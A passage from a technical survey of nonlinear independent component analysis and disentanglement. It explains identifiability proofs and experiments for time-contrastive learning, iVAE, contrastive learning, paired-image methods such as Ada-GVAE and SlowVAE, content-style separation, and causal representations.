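1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length, and label every data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to name the segment from a single data point. The network computes a vector of features h(x), and a linear classifier on top of them makes the prediction.
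3. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features.

The proof assumes that factor i has a density proportional to exp(λᵢ(s) q(zᵢ)) in segment s. The function q is the same in every segment, and only the number λᵢ(s) changes. For a Gaussian with mean zero, q(z) = −z²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance. The log-density of an observation x in segment s is then

log p_s(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) q(zᵢ) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(s),

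where J is the Jacobian of the inverse of the mixing function and Z(s) makes the density integrate to 1. The Jacobian term measures how much the mixing stretches or compresses space near x. It is unknown and may be very complicated, but it is the same in every segment.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier learns the exact log-odds of each segment against the first. For segments of equal length, these are log p_s(x) − log p₁(x). Subtracting the reference segment cancels the Jacobian term and leaves

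w_s · h(x) + b_s = Σᵢ [λᵢ(s) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) + a constant,

where w_s and b_s are the classifier's weights and bias for segment s. Collecting these equations for all segments gives L q(z) = W h(x) + β, where L is the matrix of differences λᵢ(s) − λᵢ(1). If the columns of L are linearly independent, the analyst could solve for q(z), so q(z) = A h(x) + d for some invertible matrix A and vector d. The features therefore equal the values q(zᵢ) up to a linear map and a shift, and linear ICA can remove most of that ambiguity.

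### Two examples with changing variances

The three parts of the square video have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the values of λ are (1, 1), (¼, 1) and (1, ¼). Subtracting the first pair from the others gives

L = [−¾, 0; 0, −¾],

which has rank two. If the variances had been (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the differences would have been

L = [−¾, −¾; −8/9, −8/9],

which has rank one because its columns are equal. The table shows the log-odds that a perfect classifier would learn in each case.

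| Variances of (p, r) in the segment | Log-odds against a segment with variances (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.375p² − 0.69 |
| (1, 4) | 0.375r² − 0.69 |
| (4, 4) | 0.375(p² + r²) − 1.39 |
| (9, 9) | 0.444(p² + r²) − 2.20 |

In the first video, the log-odds contain p² and r² as separate quantities, but in the second they depend only on the sum p² + r². Neither more segments of the same kind nor a better classifier would help, because the limit is in the data. Every segment of the second video has a round Gaussian distribution, which stays the same when the factors are rotated or transformed by the distance-dependent twist described earlier. The analyst therefore cannot recover the factors even up to a linear map.

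The final ICA step works if the squares are independent, because a square is never negative and so cannot be Gaussian. But if we pool the three parts of the first video, p² and r² have a covariance of −1, because one factor's variance is high only when the other's is low. Applying ICA within a single part avoids this dependence. Hyvärinen and Morioka avoided it in their simulations by drawing the λ values independently for each factor.

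The squares give the size of each deviation but not its direction. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that an analyst can recover the direction too, up to an overall choice of sign. The observations with p = 0 form a surface that divides the data space in two, and the analyst can call one side positive and the other negative. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very difficult to implement.

### Tests of time-contrastive learning

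Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial factors mixed by neural networks of varying depth. For nonlinear mixtures, it recovered the factors (up to absolute value) reasonably well, while linear ICA, an older nonlinear method and an autoencoder all failed. Recovery worsened with deeper mixing networks and improved with more segments. The classifier's accuracy fell with more segments, because some had very similar distributions, so high accuracy is not a reliable sign of good recovery.

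They also trained the network on recordings of magnetic fields from the brains of nine volunteers at rest, divided into segments of 12.5 seconds. A second classifier then used the network's features to recognise whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling something in other sessions, and it was more accurate with these features than with those from the competing methods. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it cannot establish that they match the true factors, which nobody knows for these recordings.

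*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) avoids dividing a time series into segments by hand, which it calls expensive, inaccurate and often impossible. Its model infers a hidden state for each moment and uses that state in place of the segment number. The paper also proves that the combined model is identifiable.

### Factors that depend on their own past

The factors of a time series can also be identifiable when their distribution never changes. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, assume that each factor depends on its own past but not on the other factors. Their method, permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations, (x(t), x(t − 1)), from pairs that combine x(t) with an observation from a random time. Zietlow and colleagues tested PCL on altered images.

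The network must learn how the present depends on the past to distinguish the pairs. The factors must depend fairly strongly on their past, in a way that differs from a Gaussian process. PCL can then separate factors even if they all have the same distribution, whereas an earlier proof from 2014 required every factor to have a different autocorrelation pattern.

Gaussian processes can still be unidentifiable because rotating them can leave their statistical properties unchanged. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors with equal variances each have a correlation of 0.8 between successive values, and each depends on its past only through its last value. Rotating the pair by the same angle at every moment gives two new series with the same properties. If the correlations were 0.8 and 0.3 instead, most rotations would create dependence between one series and the past of the other, which would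 help identify the factors. For Gaussian factors in general, PCL undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing but leaves a linear mixture. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) later corrected the definition of the excluded Gaussian-like factors and proved identifiability under broader conditions.

### A general auxiliary variable

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) unified the two methods. Its auxiliary variable u can be a time, the previous observation, a position in an image, a video's soundtrack, or a class label. A network learns to distinguish pairs of an observation x and its own u from pairs in which u comes from a different observation. The network's output must be a sum of terms that each combine u with one learned coordinate.

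The main assumption is that the factors are independent once u is known, though they may be dependent overall. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives the example of two signals that both depend on the same angle and also contain separate random noise. The shared angle makes the signals dependent, but among observations with the same angle, they differ only by their separate noise. Ordinary ICA cannot recover the signals perfectly, but a method that observes the angle can use their conditional independence.

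The proof resembles the earlier one for linear ICA. Write qᵢ(zᵢ, u) for the log-density of factor i given u, and suppose that the true factors are some function v of the learned coordinates y. Because the network's output is a sum of separate terms, differentiating it by two different coordinates yⱼ and yₖ gives zero. This leads to

Σᵢ [qᵢ″ (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c(y),

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to zᵢ. The right-hand side does not depend on u, so subtracting the equation for a reference value u₀ removes it. What remains is a set of linear equations in the derivatives of v. Each of the n factors contributes a slope qᵢ′ and a curvature qᵢ″. If 2n further values of u change these 2n quantities in linearly independent ways, every product (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) must be zero. No factor can then depend on two learned coordinates, and the only remaining ambiguities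 are order and a separate stretching of each factor.

The theorem therefore requires at least 2n + 1 values of u, or 21 for ten factors. It doesn't cover Gaussians that change only in variance, because their slope and curvature change in proportion, so they supply only n independent directions. A separate theorem covers these simpler cases with n + 1 values, but it guarantees recovering only a linear mixture of functions of the factors, such as their squares, as in time-contrastive learning. In simulations with five factors and 65,536 data points, the new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning.

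### The identifiable VAE

The methods above return the factors but do not model the data, so they cannot generate new observations. Khemakhem and colleagues added the auxiliary variable u to a VAE and called the result an identifiable VAE, or iVAE. In this model, the distribution of the hidden variables depends on u. A table or a neural network maps u to the parameters of this distribution, such as a mean and a variance for each hidden variable. The encoder receives both x and u, and training is otherwise unchanged.

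The model assumes that x = g(z) + ε, where g gives different outputs for different factor values and ε is noise that does not depend on z. There may be fewer factors than observed variables, as with images. Given u, the factors must be independent, and each must have a density proportional to

Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)),

with k fixed functions Tᵢ₁, …, Tᵢₖ for each factor. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has k = 2, with functions z and z². The variability condition requires nk + 1 values of u such that the matrix of differences λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) is invertible. This is the same kind of condition as the one on L above.

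Khemakhem and colleagues first remove the noise by showing that if two models produce the same distribution of noisy data and share the same noise distribution, their noise-free data must also have the same distribution. This requires the Fourier transform of the noise density to be non-zero almost everywhere. Subtracting a reference condition then removes the Jacobian terms, as before. The true functions T(z) therefore equal a linear map of the learned ones plus a shift.

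Further theorems reduce the linear ambiguity to reordering in most cases. One covers k ≥ 2 and requires somewhat smoother functions. If both the true and the learned factors are Gaussians with changing means and variances, each factor is then determined up to scale and shift, because no other stretching turns z and z² into combinations of z and z². Another theorem covers k = 1 if the function T both rises and falls, as z² does. Its proof uses simple geometry to rule out mixtures such as y² = z₁² + z₂², where y is a learned coordinate. The right-hand side is zero at a single point, but a smooth coordinate of a plane is zero along a whole curve. An iVAE that meets these conditions therefore doesn't need a separate ICA step.

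The linear ambiguity can't be removed if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. Suppose u is a class label that moves the centre of a round Gaussian cloud without altering its shape. Rotating all the centres and clouds together gives another model of the same form, and the decoder can undo the rotation. Adding more classes would not remove the ambiguity, no matter how far apart their centres were.

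In simulations with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. These other VAEs did not use the segment labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the labels. Time-contrastive learning, which also used them, did only slightly worse than iVAE on the same data.

Khemakhem and colleagues then constructed a case in which the mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone could identify the segment. The classifier in time-contrastive learning achieved high accuracy without separating the factors, and recovered them poorly. In theory, it should still learn the exact log-odds, but training does little to refine them once the classifier is almost always right. iVAE avoided the problem because it is trained to model all of the data.

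The theory assumes that the encoder can represent the true distribution of factors given the data, and that training finds the best solution with unlimited data. It also does not cover discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that it did after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible in such cases.

### How contrastive learning can invert the mixing

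Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give related images similar representations and unrelated images different ones. The related images, called a positive pair, are usually two altered copies of the same photograph. One image in the pair acts as an auxiliary variable for the other, because it changes which factor values are likely. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that this training can recover the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

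They studied a common objective called InfoNCE. For an image x, its partner x̃ and M unrelated images xₘ, the loss is

−log [e^{f(x)·f(x̃)/τ} / (e^{f(x)·f(x̃)/τ} + Σₘ e^{f(x)·f(xₘ)/τ})],

where f is the encoder and τ is a constant. The loss is low when f(x) has a larger inner product with its partner's representation than with the others. The theorem makes strong assumptions about the factors:

- The vector of factors has length 1 and is uniformly distributed over a sphere.
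- Given one image's factors z, the density of its partner's factors z̃ is proportional to e^{κ z·z̃}, so it falls off equally in every direction from z.
- Different factor values always produce different images.

The encoder must also be flexible enough, and the number of unrelated images must tend to infinity. The loss then approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of the partner's factors and the distribution implied by the encoder. It is lowest when the two distributions match. The combined map h from factors to representation must then preserve all inner products, up to a constant, which only rotations and reflections of the sphere do.

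The rotation remains because the assumed distribution treats all directions alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also consider factors spread uniformly over a box or another convex region, where the partner's density falls exponentially with distance. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each factor, rotation changes it. For example, a step of length 1 along one axis has a sum of 1, but a 45-degree rotation raises the sum to about 1.41. An encoder trained with the matching objective then recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale.

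In simulations with ten artificial factors, many of these assumptions were unnecessary for linear recovery, and R² stayed above 0.98 even when the distributions did not match the theory. Recovery of the individual factors was less robust, and the MCC fell to between 0.44 and 0.60 when the encoder's output was unbounded and the true or assumed distribution of pairs was Gaussian. Recovery also failed when the factors were more tightly clustered overall than within positive pairs, because unrelated images then looked as similar as related ones.

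A harder test used 250,000 rendered images of an object. The images varied in ten factors, including position, rotation, colour and lighting. The factors were uniformly distributed over a box.

| How the pairs were chosen | Space for the encoder's output | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes in the factors | Box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian changes in the factors | Unbounded | 0.96 | 0.55 |
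| Gaussian changes in the factors | Sphere | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Standard image alterations | Sphere | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The theorem does not guarantee the high MCC in the first row, where the changes are Gaussian. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute a similar result in their simulations to the shape of the box, whose sides line up with the factors. The last row is closest to ordinary practice, and its R² is less than half that of the first. This row is a clear exception to Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive learning recovers the factors even when the assumptions are severely violated.

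Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *InfoNCE*. Standard alterations change some factors far more than others. Cropping a photograph to a small area can drastically change an object's apparent position, while blurring it changes sharpness only moderately. Neither is meant to change what the object is. The 2021 theorem assumes that all factors change equally. When they don't, the encoder tends to lose information about the factors that vary most.

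Their own objective learns a separate weight for each coordinate. They prove that it recovers the factors up to rotations among those that vary equally, so if every factor varied by a different amount, only the factors' signs and order would remain ambiguous. On two standard collections of photographs, the new objective recovered more of the lost information but reduced classification accuracy. Discarding some factors evidently helps classification, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a representation contains all the true factors.

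### When side information is not enough

Too few segments or label values may leave some factors unidentified. For zero-mean Gaussians with changing variances, a label with two values gives only one row of differences, so the theorems do not cover more than one factor. The theorems state sufficient conditions, and an analyst may sometimes succeed with fewer segments or label values than they require. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that if only some factors change between segments, time-contrastive learning can recover those and leave out the rest.

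Weak variation is harder to notice. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example in which the variances of two factors are u and u². Any three different positive values of u satisfy the variability condition. But if u takes the values 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the changes in the two variances are almost proportional, so L is close to having rank one. Solving for q(z₁) and q(z₂) can then magnify errors in the log-odds by a factor of about 350, compared with 1.3 for the variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Khemakhem and colleagues point out that randomly chosen parameters satisfy the condition with probability one, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible but not that it is usable with a realistic amount of data.

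A badly chosen auxiliary variable can violate conditional independence. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give the example of using an observed variable, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, as the auxiliary variable. Once x₁ is known, z₁ determines z₂, so the factors are completely dependent. The auxiliary variable has to supply information that is not already in x, because otherwise anyone could compute one from the data and evade the impossibility result.

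An auxiliary variable may also reflect something irrelevant. When Hyvärinen and Morioka trained one classifier to distinguish segments from all their brain recordings, it mainly learned artificial differences between sessions. They solved this by giving each session its own classifier on top of a shared feature network, so the features had to capture changes within sessions.

Analysts can partly check these assumptions by testing whether the recovered factors are independent within each condition, preferably on new data. With a single condition this test means little, since factors built by Darmois's construction always pass it. With many conditions, a failure suggests that the auxiliary variable or the model is wrong. A pass is not proof, because in the video with variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the edges are independent in every segment, just as position and size are.

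The theorems also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither the general auxiliary-variable method nor iVAE comes with a guarantee for finite samples, so users do not know how much data they need. Having many conditions is not enough, because each one must contain enough observations to show how its distribution differs from the others. Dividing a recording of fixed length into more segments provides more conditions but leaves fewer observations in each.

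## Learning from paired observations and a few labels

A pair of images that differ in only some factors can directly test a representation, because one that mixes factors will change in too many coordinates. In the earlier example with two uniform factors, raising z₁ from 0.50 to 0.84 moved both coordinates of the rival representation from 0.50 to about 0.76. Given that only one factor changed, a learner can therefore reject the rival, even though its coordinates are independent and uniform.

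As with the video segments, the result depends on how the program makes the data. If it moves one edge of the white square at a time, the learner should find the edges instead of the centre and size.

An early attempt, *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017), trained an encoder and a decoder on pairs labelled with the attribute that had changed. Training for good reconstructions could fail to separate the factors if the representation had too many dimensions, and the paper found no general guarantee that a model would disentangle every factor.

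### Knowing only how many factors changed

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the factors from pairs of images without knowing which factors changed between them. In their model, a process draws d independent factors and applies a mixing function to produce the first image. It then picks k factors at random, gives them new values (in effect an intervention on those factors) and applies the same function to produce the second image. The learner sees many such pairs and knows k.

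According to the theorem, if a model with this structure reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, each of its coordinates is a one-to-one function of a single true factor. The factors must have continuous distributions, and the mixing function must be smooth with a smooth inverse. The sets of shared factors must also vary enough that, for every factor, there is a nonzero probability that it is the only one held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

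To see how the proof works, suppose there are three factors, position, size and colour, and exactly one changes in each pair. When only colour changes, the model must hold two of its three coordinates constant, so those two cannot depend on colour. It must also hold two constant when only size changes, so those cannot depend on size. The two groups share at least one coordinate, which can depend only on position. The groups cannot be identical, because then two coordinates would depend on position alone and the model would have too little information to reproduce the images.

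Taken literally, the condition on shared sets requires k, the number of factors that change, to be at least (d − 1)/2, because with a smaller k any two shared sets have more than one factor in common. This excludes the case where one of five factors changes. The argument should still work in that case if one compares more than two shared sets, because the four that contain position have only position in common.

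Real pairs rarely come with a known k, so the practical algorithm, called Ada-GVAE, estimates the shared coordinates separately for each pair:

1. Encode both images. For each coordinate i, compute the divergence δᵢ between the two Gaussians that the encoder returns, which is zero if they are identical.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
3. Treat every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and replace its two Gaussians with one that has their average mean and average variance.
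4. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

A variant, Ada-ML-VAE, multiplies the two Gaussians instead of averaging them, which gives more weight to the one with lower variance. In both versions, the decoder receives a single distribution for each shared coordinate, so the model has to encode differences between the images in the other coordinates.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. Locatello and colleagues say that it always gives the right k once the encoder is disentangled, but this is true only if the real changes are of comparable size. For example, with divergences of 0, 1 and 10, the threshold is 5, so the algorithm averages the second coordinate even though it changed.

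### Results with pairs

The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs against 9,000 unsupervised models of the kinds in the 2019 study. The researchers made the pairs artificially, by resampling at least one factor but never all of them. The table gives median DCI Disentanglement scores for the experiments in which the number of resampled factors varied from pair to pair. The first column of scores gives the highest median among the six unsupervised objectives.

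| Data set | Best unsupervised | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.479 |
| Cars3D | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.540 |
| SmallNORB | 0.327 | 0.341 | 0.338 |
| Shapes3D | 0.709 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| MPI3D | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.401 |

Training on pairs nearly solved the problem on Shapes3D but hardly helped on SmallNORB. On the real images of MPI3D, even Ada-GVAE scored far below perfect. Locatello and colleagues point out that VAEs struggle to reconstruct the very detailed or very small objects in SmallNORB and MPI3D. Scores were highest when only one factor changed between the images in a pair, and fell towards those of an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed.

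The researchers used reconstruction loss, which needs no labels, to choose among the models trained on pairs. Reconstruction loss had been a poor guide in the 2019 study, but with pairs, an entangled model has to average coordinates that contain information about what changed, which makes its reconstructions worse. Models chosen this way were competitive even with unsupervised models chosen using the true factors. Lower loss also tended to accompany more accurate classifiers, including classifiers tested on values of a factor that were missing from their training data (for example, trained only on red objects and tested on other colours).

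Labeling which factor changed within a pair can help or hurt the older GVAE method. The label generally improved GVAE's scores when exactly one factor had changed. When several had changed but the label identified only one, performance dropped because GVAE treated all the others as shared.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies a similar idea to pairs of texts. Its model represents the difference between two texts' activations as changes in as few concepts as possible.

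### Which supervision guarantees what

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with a factor if holding the coordinate fixed also holds the factor fixed, even when the other coordinates change. It is restricted to a factor if changing the coordinate alone changes no other factor. A coordinate that meets both conditions disentangles the factor.

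The white square shows that a coordinate can have one property without the other. Suppose a model describes the square by its centre and its left edge. Fixing the centre coordinate fixes the position, so this coordinate is consistent with position. But changing it while the left edge stays put also changes the size, so it is not restricted to position. The left-edge coordinate is restricted to size, because changing it alone affects only the size, but it is not consistent with size, because fixing it does not fix the size.

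This model also shows why labels for one factor may not be enough. Its first coordinate would match position labels perfectly, but nothing in those labels keeps information about position out of the second coordinate. Shu and colleagues proved which guarantees follow from each kind of supervision when a model matches the resulting data exactly:

| What the learner receives | Guarantee for factor i |
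|---|---|
| Labels for factor i | Consistency |
| Pairs that share only factor i | Consistency |
| Pairs marked with which image has the larger value of i | Consistency |
| Pairs in which only factor i changes | Restrictiveness |
| One of these kinds of supervision for every factor | Full disentanglement |

The last row holds because consistency for every factor implies restrictiveness for every factor, and vice versa. Guarantees also combine by intersection. If position and size change in one collection of pairs, and position and colour change in another, training on both yields a coordinate restricted to position. Unlike Ada-GVAE, these methods require knowing which factors each pair shares, but the theorems allow the factors to be dependent. The theorems also require a method to work for every possible true model, which excludes methods that succeed only because their inductive bias happens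 to suit the true model.

Shu and colleagues tested the predicted guarantees with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The guarantees mostly held. Five of six tests of the intersection rule agreed with the theory, and the researchers traced the exception to a model that had failed to match the data. Supervising every factor gave consistently high MIG scores.

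Unexpectedly, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models of Shapes3D, each trained for only one of the two properties on a single factor. Neither property implies the other, so the supervision cannot explain the correlation, which must come from the models' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues suspect that it led earlier researchers to believe that labelling a factor was enough to disentangle it.

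### Two instruments and separate noise

A pair can also consist of two recordings of the same event, such as two people's brain responses to one stimulus. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, consider the case where each recording has a different, unknown mixing function. They compare the task to deciphering a Rosetta Stone with two texts, both in unknown languages.

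If both recordings were noiseless functions of the same factors z, the second would not help identify them. An analyst could replace z with an entangled version T(z) and adjust both mixing functions to compensate, leaving the joint distribution of the recordings unchanged. Noise can rule out T(z) if it disturbs each factor separately before the mixing. A disturbance to z₁ alone would change both coordinates of T(z), so the noise in those coordinates would not be separate.

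The method trains a classifier to tell matching recordings from mismatched ones, much as the auxiliary-variable methods do. It requires "sufficiently distinct views", a condition closely related to the earlier one on slopes and curvatures of log-densities. Given unlimited data, the results depend on where the noise is:

- If one recording is noiseless, the method recovers the factors up to order and a separate stretching of each.
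- If both are noisy, it recovers a noisy version of the factors from each recording, with matching coordinates. The error disappears as the noise in one recording goes to zero.
- With infinitely many recordings and additive noise that averages zero, the noise cancels. Under further conditions, only order, scale and shift remain unknown.

The first case includes permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), with the next moment of a time series as the second recording.

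### Sparse changes in natural video

Video supplies pairs without anyone constructing them, but a factor seldom stays exactly the same between neighbouring frames. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured how objects change between frames, using more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines from YouTube videos and a data set for self-driving cars. The objects' horizontal position, vertical position and size usually changed very little but occasionally jumped.

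The model gives the change Δ in each factor a density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α). A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values put more weight on tiny changes and large jumps. Fitting this density to the videos gave α ≈ 0.5. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian factors and a model that uses the correct λ and α. It shows that if α is below 2, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign, because rotating them would alter the distribution of changes, as with the contrastive pairs described earlier.

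SlowVAE, the VAE built on this idea, uses α = 1 for convenience. The table compares it with PCL and Ada-GVAE over ten seeds. Natural Sprites contains simple shapes that move and grow as objects in the YouTube videos did. The pedestrian masks are outlines from real driving footage.

| Pairs | Score | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, some factors resampled | DCI | 0.424 | 0.323 | 0.477 |
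| dSprites, sparse changes | DCI | 0.520 | 0.390 | 0.654 |
| Natural Sprites, discrete | DCI | 0.143 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous | MCC | 0.517 | 0.484 | 0.491 |
| Pedestrian masks, 0.05 s apart | MCC | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.661 |
| Pedestrian masks, 0.15 s apart | MCC | 0.585 | 0.676 | 0.796 |

SlowVAE clearly outperforms the other methods on dSprites with sparse changes and on the more widely spaced masks. The result in the first row is less convincing, since Ada-GVAE's median in its original study was 0.479 on similar pairs. The best evidence for the theory comes from a control experiment, in which replacing the sparse prior with a Gaussian one (α = 2) made the results much worse.

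No method did well on Natural Sprites. Klindt and colleagues suggest that shape categories and angles are hard to score. Another possible reason is that shape and orientation never change within a pair, so the pairs contain no information for separating the two from each other. The videos also violate the independence assumption, because an object that moves towards the camera changes in both position and apparent size.

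### Content and style

In data augmentation, researchers crop, recolour or blur a photograph to make a second version of it, and normally some factors never change within such a pair. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call these unchanged factors content, c, and those that may change style, s. They prove that training can recover the content as a block, meaning that the representation equals h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information about the content and none that comes from the style alone.

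The version closest to common practice trains an encoder f, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to minimise

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x̃ is the altered version of the image x and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. The first term penalises any dependence on style. The second rewards the encoder for keeping as much information as it can, and the only information it can keep without a penalty is content. Contrastive training with InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of unrelated images grows.

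The theorem allows content factors to depend on each other and to influence style. But it requires that the encoder have as many outputs as there are content factors, that every style factor sometimes change, and that the same mixing function could have produced the altered images.

The key step of the proof is Darmois's construction, which turns the content into independent uniform variables. This makes the first term zero and the entropy as high as possible. Any other minimiser must reach the same values, so it cannot depend on style. The construction also shows why the factors inside the block stay mixed. Taking the content factors in a different order generally gives different uniform variables, but the objective has the same value for both. If an augmentation changes only a square's colour, the learner can separate colour from geometry but may still mix position with size.

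von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on five artificial content factors and five style factors. Nonlinear predictions of content from the representation had an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, R² was 0.07 when all factors were independent, 0.37 when factors depended on others within their own block, and 0.80 when content also influenced style. Some of the last figure is unavoidable, because content then predicts style. The 0.37 is harder to excuse: content and style were still independent of each other, so some style must have leaked into the representation.

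The second test used rendered images of seven kinds of object. With small crops as the only augmentation, a classifier identified the object 14% of the time, which is chance level, while the representation predicted the background's hue perfectly. Colour distortion alone gave 42% accuracy on the object, and combining it with small crops gave 100%. Object class was supposed to be content in all three cases, so the theorem by itself does not explain the failures. Cropping leaves the background hue intact, so the encoder could evidently match image pairs by hue and ignore the object.

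Image alterations are also an imprecise way to choose what counts as style. With small crops and colour distortion together, the representation still predicted the object's position with an R² of 0.69. When the researchers changed the true positions and hues instead, the R² fell to 0.22.

### How far a hundred labels go

Labels can separate factors that no available pair distinguishes, and a person can often supply a few with little effort. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, 2019) trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D to find out how many labels are needed. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images is 0.5% of Cars3D and 0.01% of dSprites.

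The first part of the study used labels only to choose among finished models. The researchers trained 23,040 models without labels, scored them on the small labelled sets, and compared the rankings with those from 10,000 fresh examples. With 100 labels, MIG and DCI Disentanglement generally ranked the models well. The SAP score did worse with 100 labels but improved with 1,000. It trains classifiers on the labelled images, and 100 images cannot cover the 183 car types in Cars3D.

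Imprecise labels did little damage. Locatello and colleagues grouped each factor's values into at most five bins, gave each label a 10% chance of being random, or labelled only two factors. Binning did not harm selection and even helped the SAP score, while random errors had a slight effect. Labelling only two factors hurt most, although the rankings remained useful. They therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

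Selection requires training dozens of models first, and at least one must be good. The alternative is to add a term to the VAE's loss that pushes its coordinates towards the labelled values. With as few as 100 labels, this gave better disentanglement and better performance on later tasks than selection did.

### When the factors are correlated

Most of these experiments used independent factors, whereas real collections contain few tall people with small feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study the effect of such correlations. They changed how often combinations of two factors c₁ and c₂ appeared in dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, sampling them with probability proportional to

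exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²),

where α matches the two factors' ranges. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 relative to those ranges, with smaller values giving stronger correlation, and also trained on uncorrelated data.

An ordinary VAE assumes that its hidden variables are independent, which works against disentanglement when the factors are correlated. A model that disentangled body height from foot length would sample the two independently, so it would generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can reach the best possible likelihood on correlated factors only if it is entangled. When the factors are independent, entangled and disentangled models can fit the data equally well. A more flexible prior could let a disentangled model fit correlated factors too, but entangled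 models would then fit them equally well.

The six unsupervised objectives from the 2019 study did not overcome this bias. The researchers correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D (σ = 0.2) and trained 180 models. Even in the model with the highest DCI score, two coordinates each mixed size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other captured the smaller variation across it.

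Träuble and colleagues found that a small number of labels can correct the entangled coordinates after training, and that Ada-GVAE can separate the factors during training if suitable pairs are available. The proof behind Ada-GVAE assumes independent factors, so it does not cover correlated ones, but the mechanism still applies. A pair in which only the size changes shows that size and angle can vary separately, however strongly they are correlated across the collection. Such pairs may be impossible to obtain where separation matters most, as when a fair decision requires separating a person's sex or race from other attributes.

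## Factors that cause one another, and learning from interventions

Methods that look for independent coordinates give the wrong answer when one factor causes another. Suppose a camera photographs a room that has a window and an automatic lamp, whose sensor dims it as the daylight gets stronger. Let D be the daylight and L the lamp's brightness, both measured from their averages, with

D = ε_D and L = −D + ε_L.

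The noise terms ε_D and ε_L represent the weather and the sensor's errors, and are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Daylight D and lamp brightness L then have a correlation of about −0.71, so a method that requires independent coordinates cannot return these two factors. It could return D and the total light L + D, because the total equals ε_L, which is independent of D.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call this kind of answer a "spurious ICA solution". It replaces the factors with the noise terms behind them. Since the noise terms determine the factors, the mixing function can absorb that step, and the fit is as good as before.

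The total light is a poor choice of factor because nobody can change it without changing the lamp or the daylight. The lamp is a better choice because a person can turn it up or down while the daylight stays the same. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) uses this criterion, requiring factors that someone could intervene on separately. It gives the example of sinks and mirrors, which tend to appear in the same images but are still distinct things.

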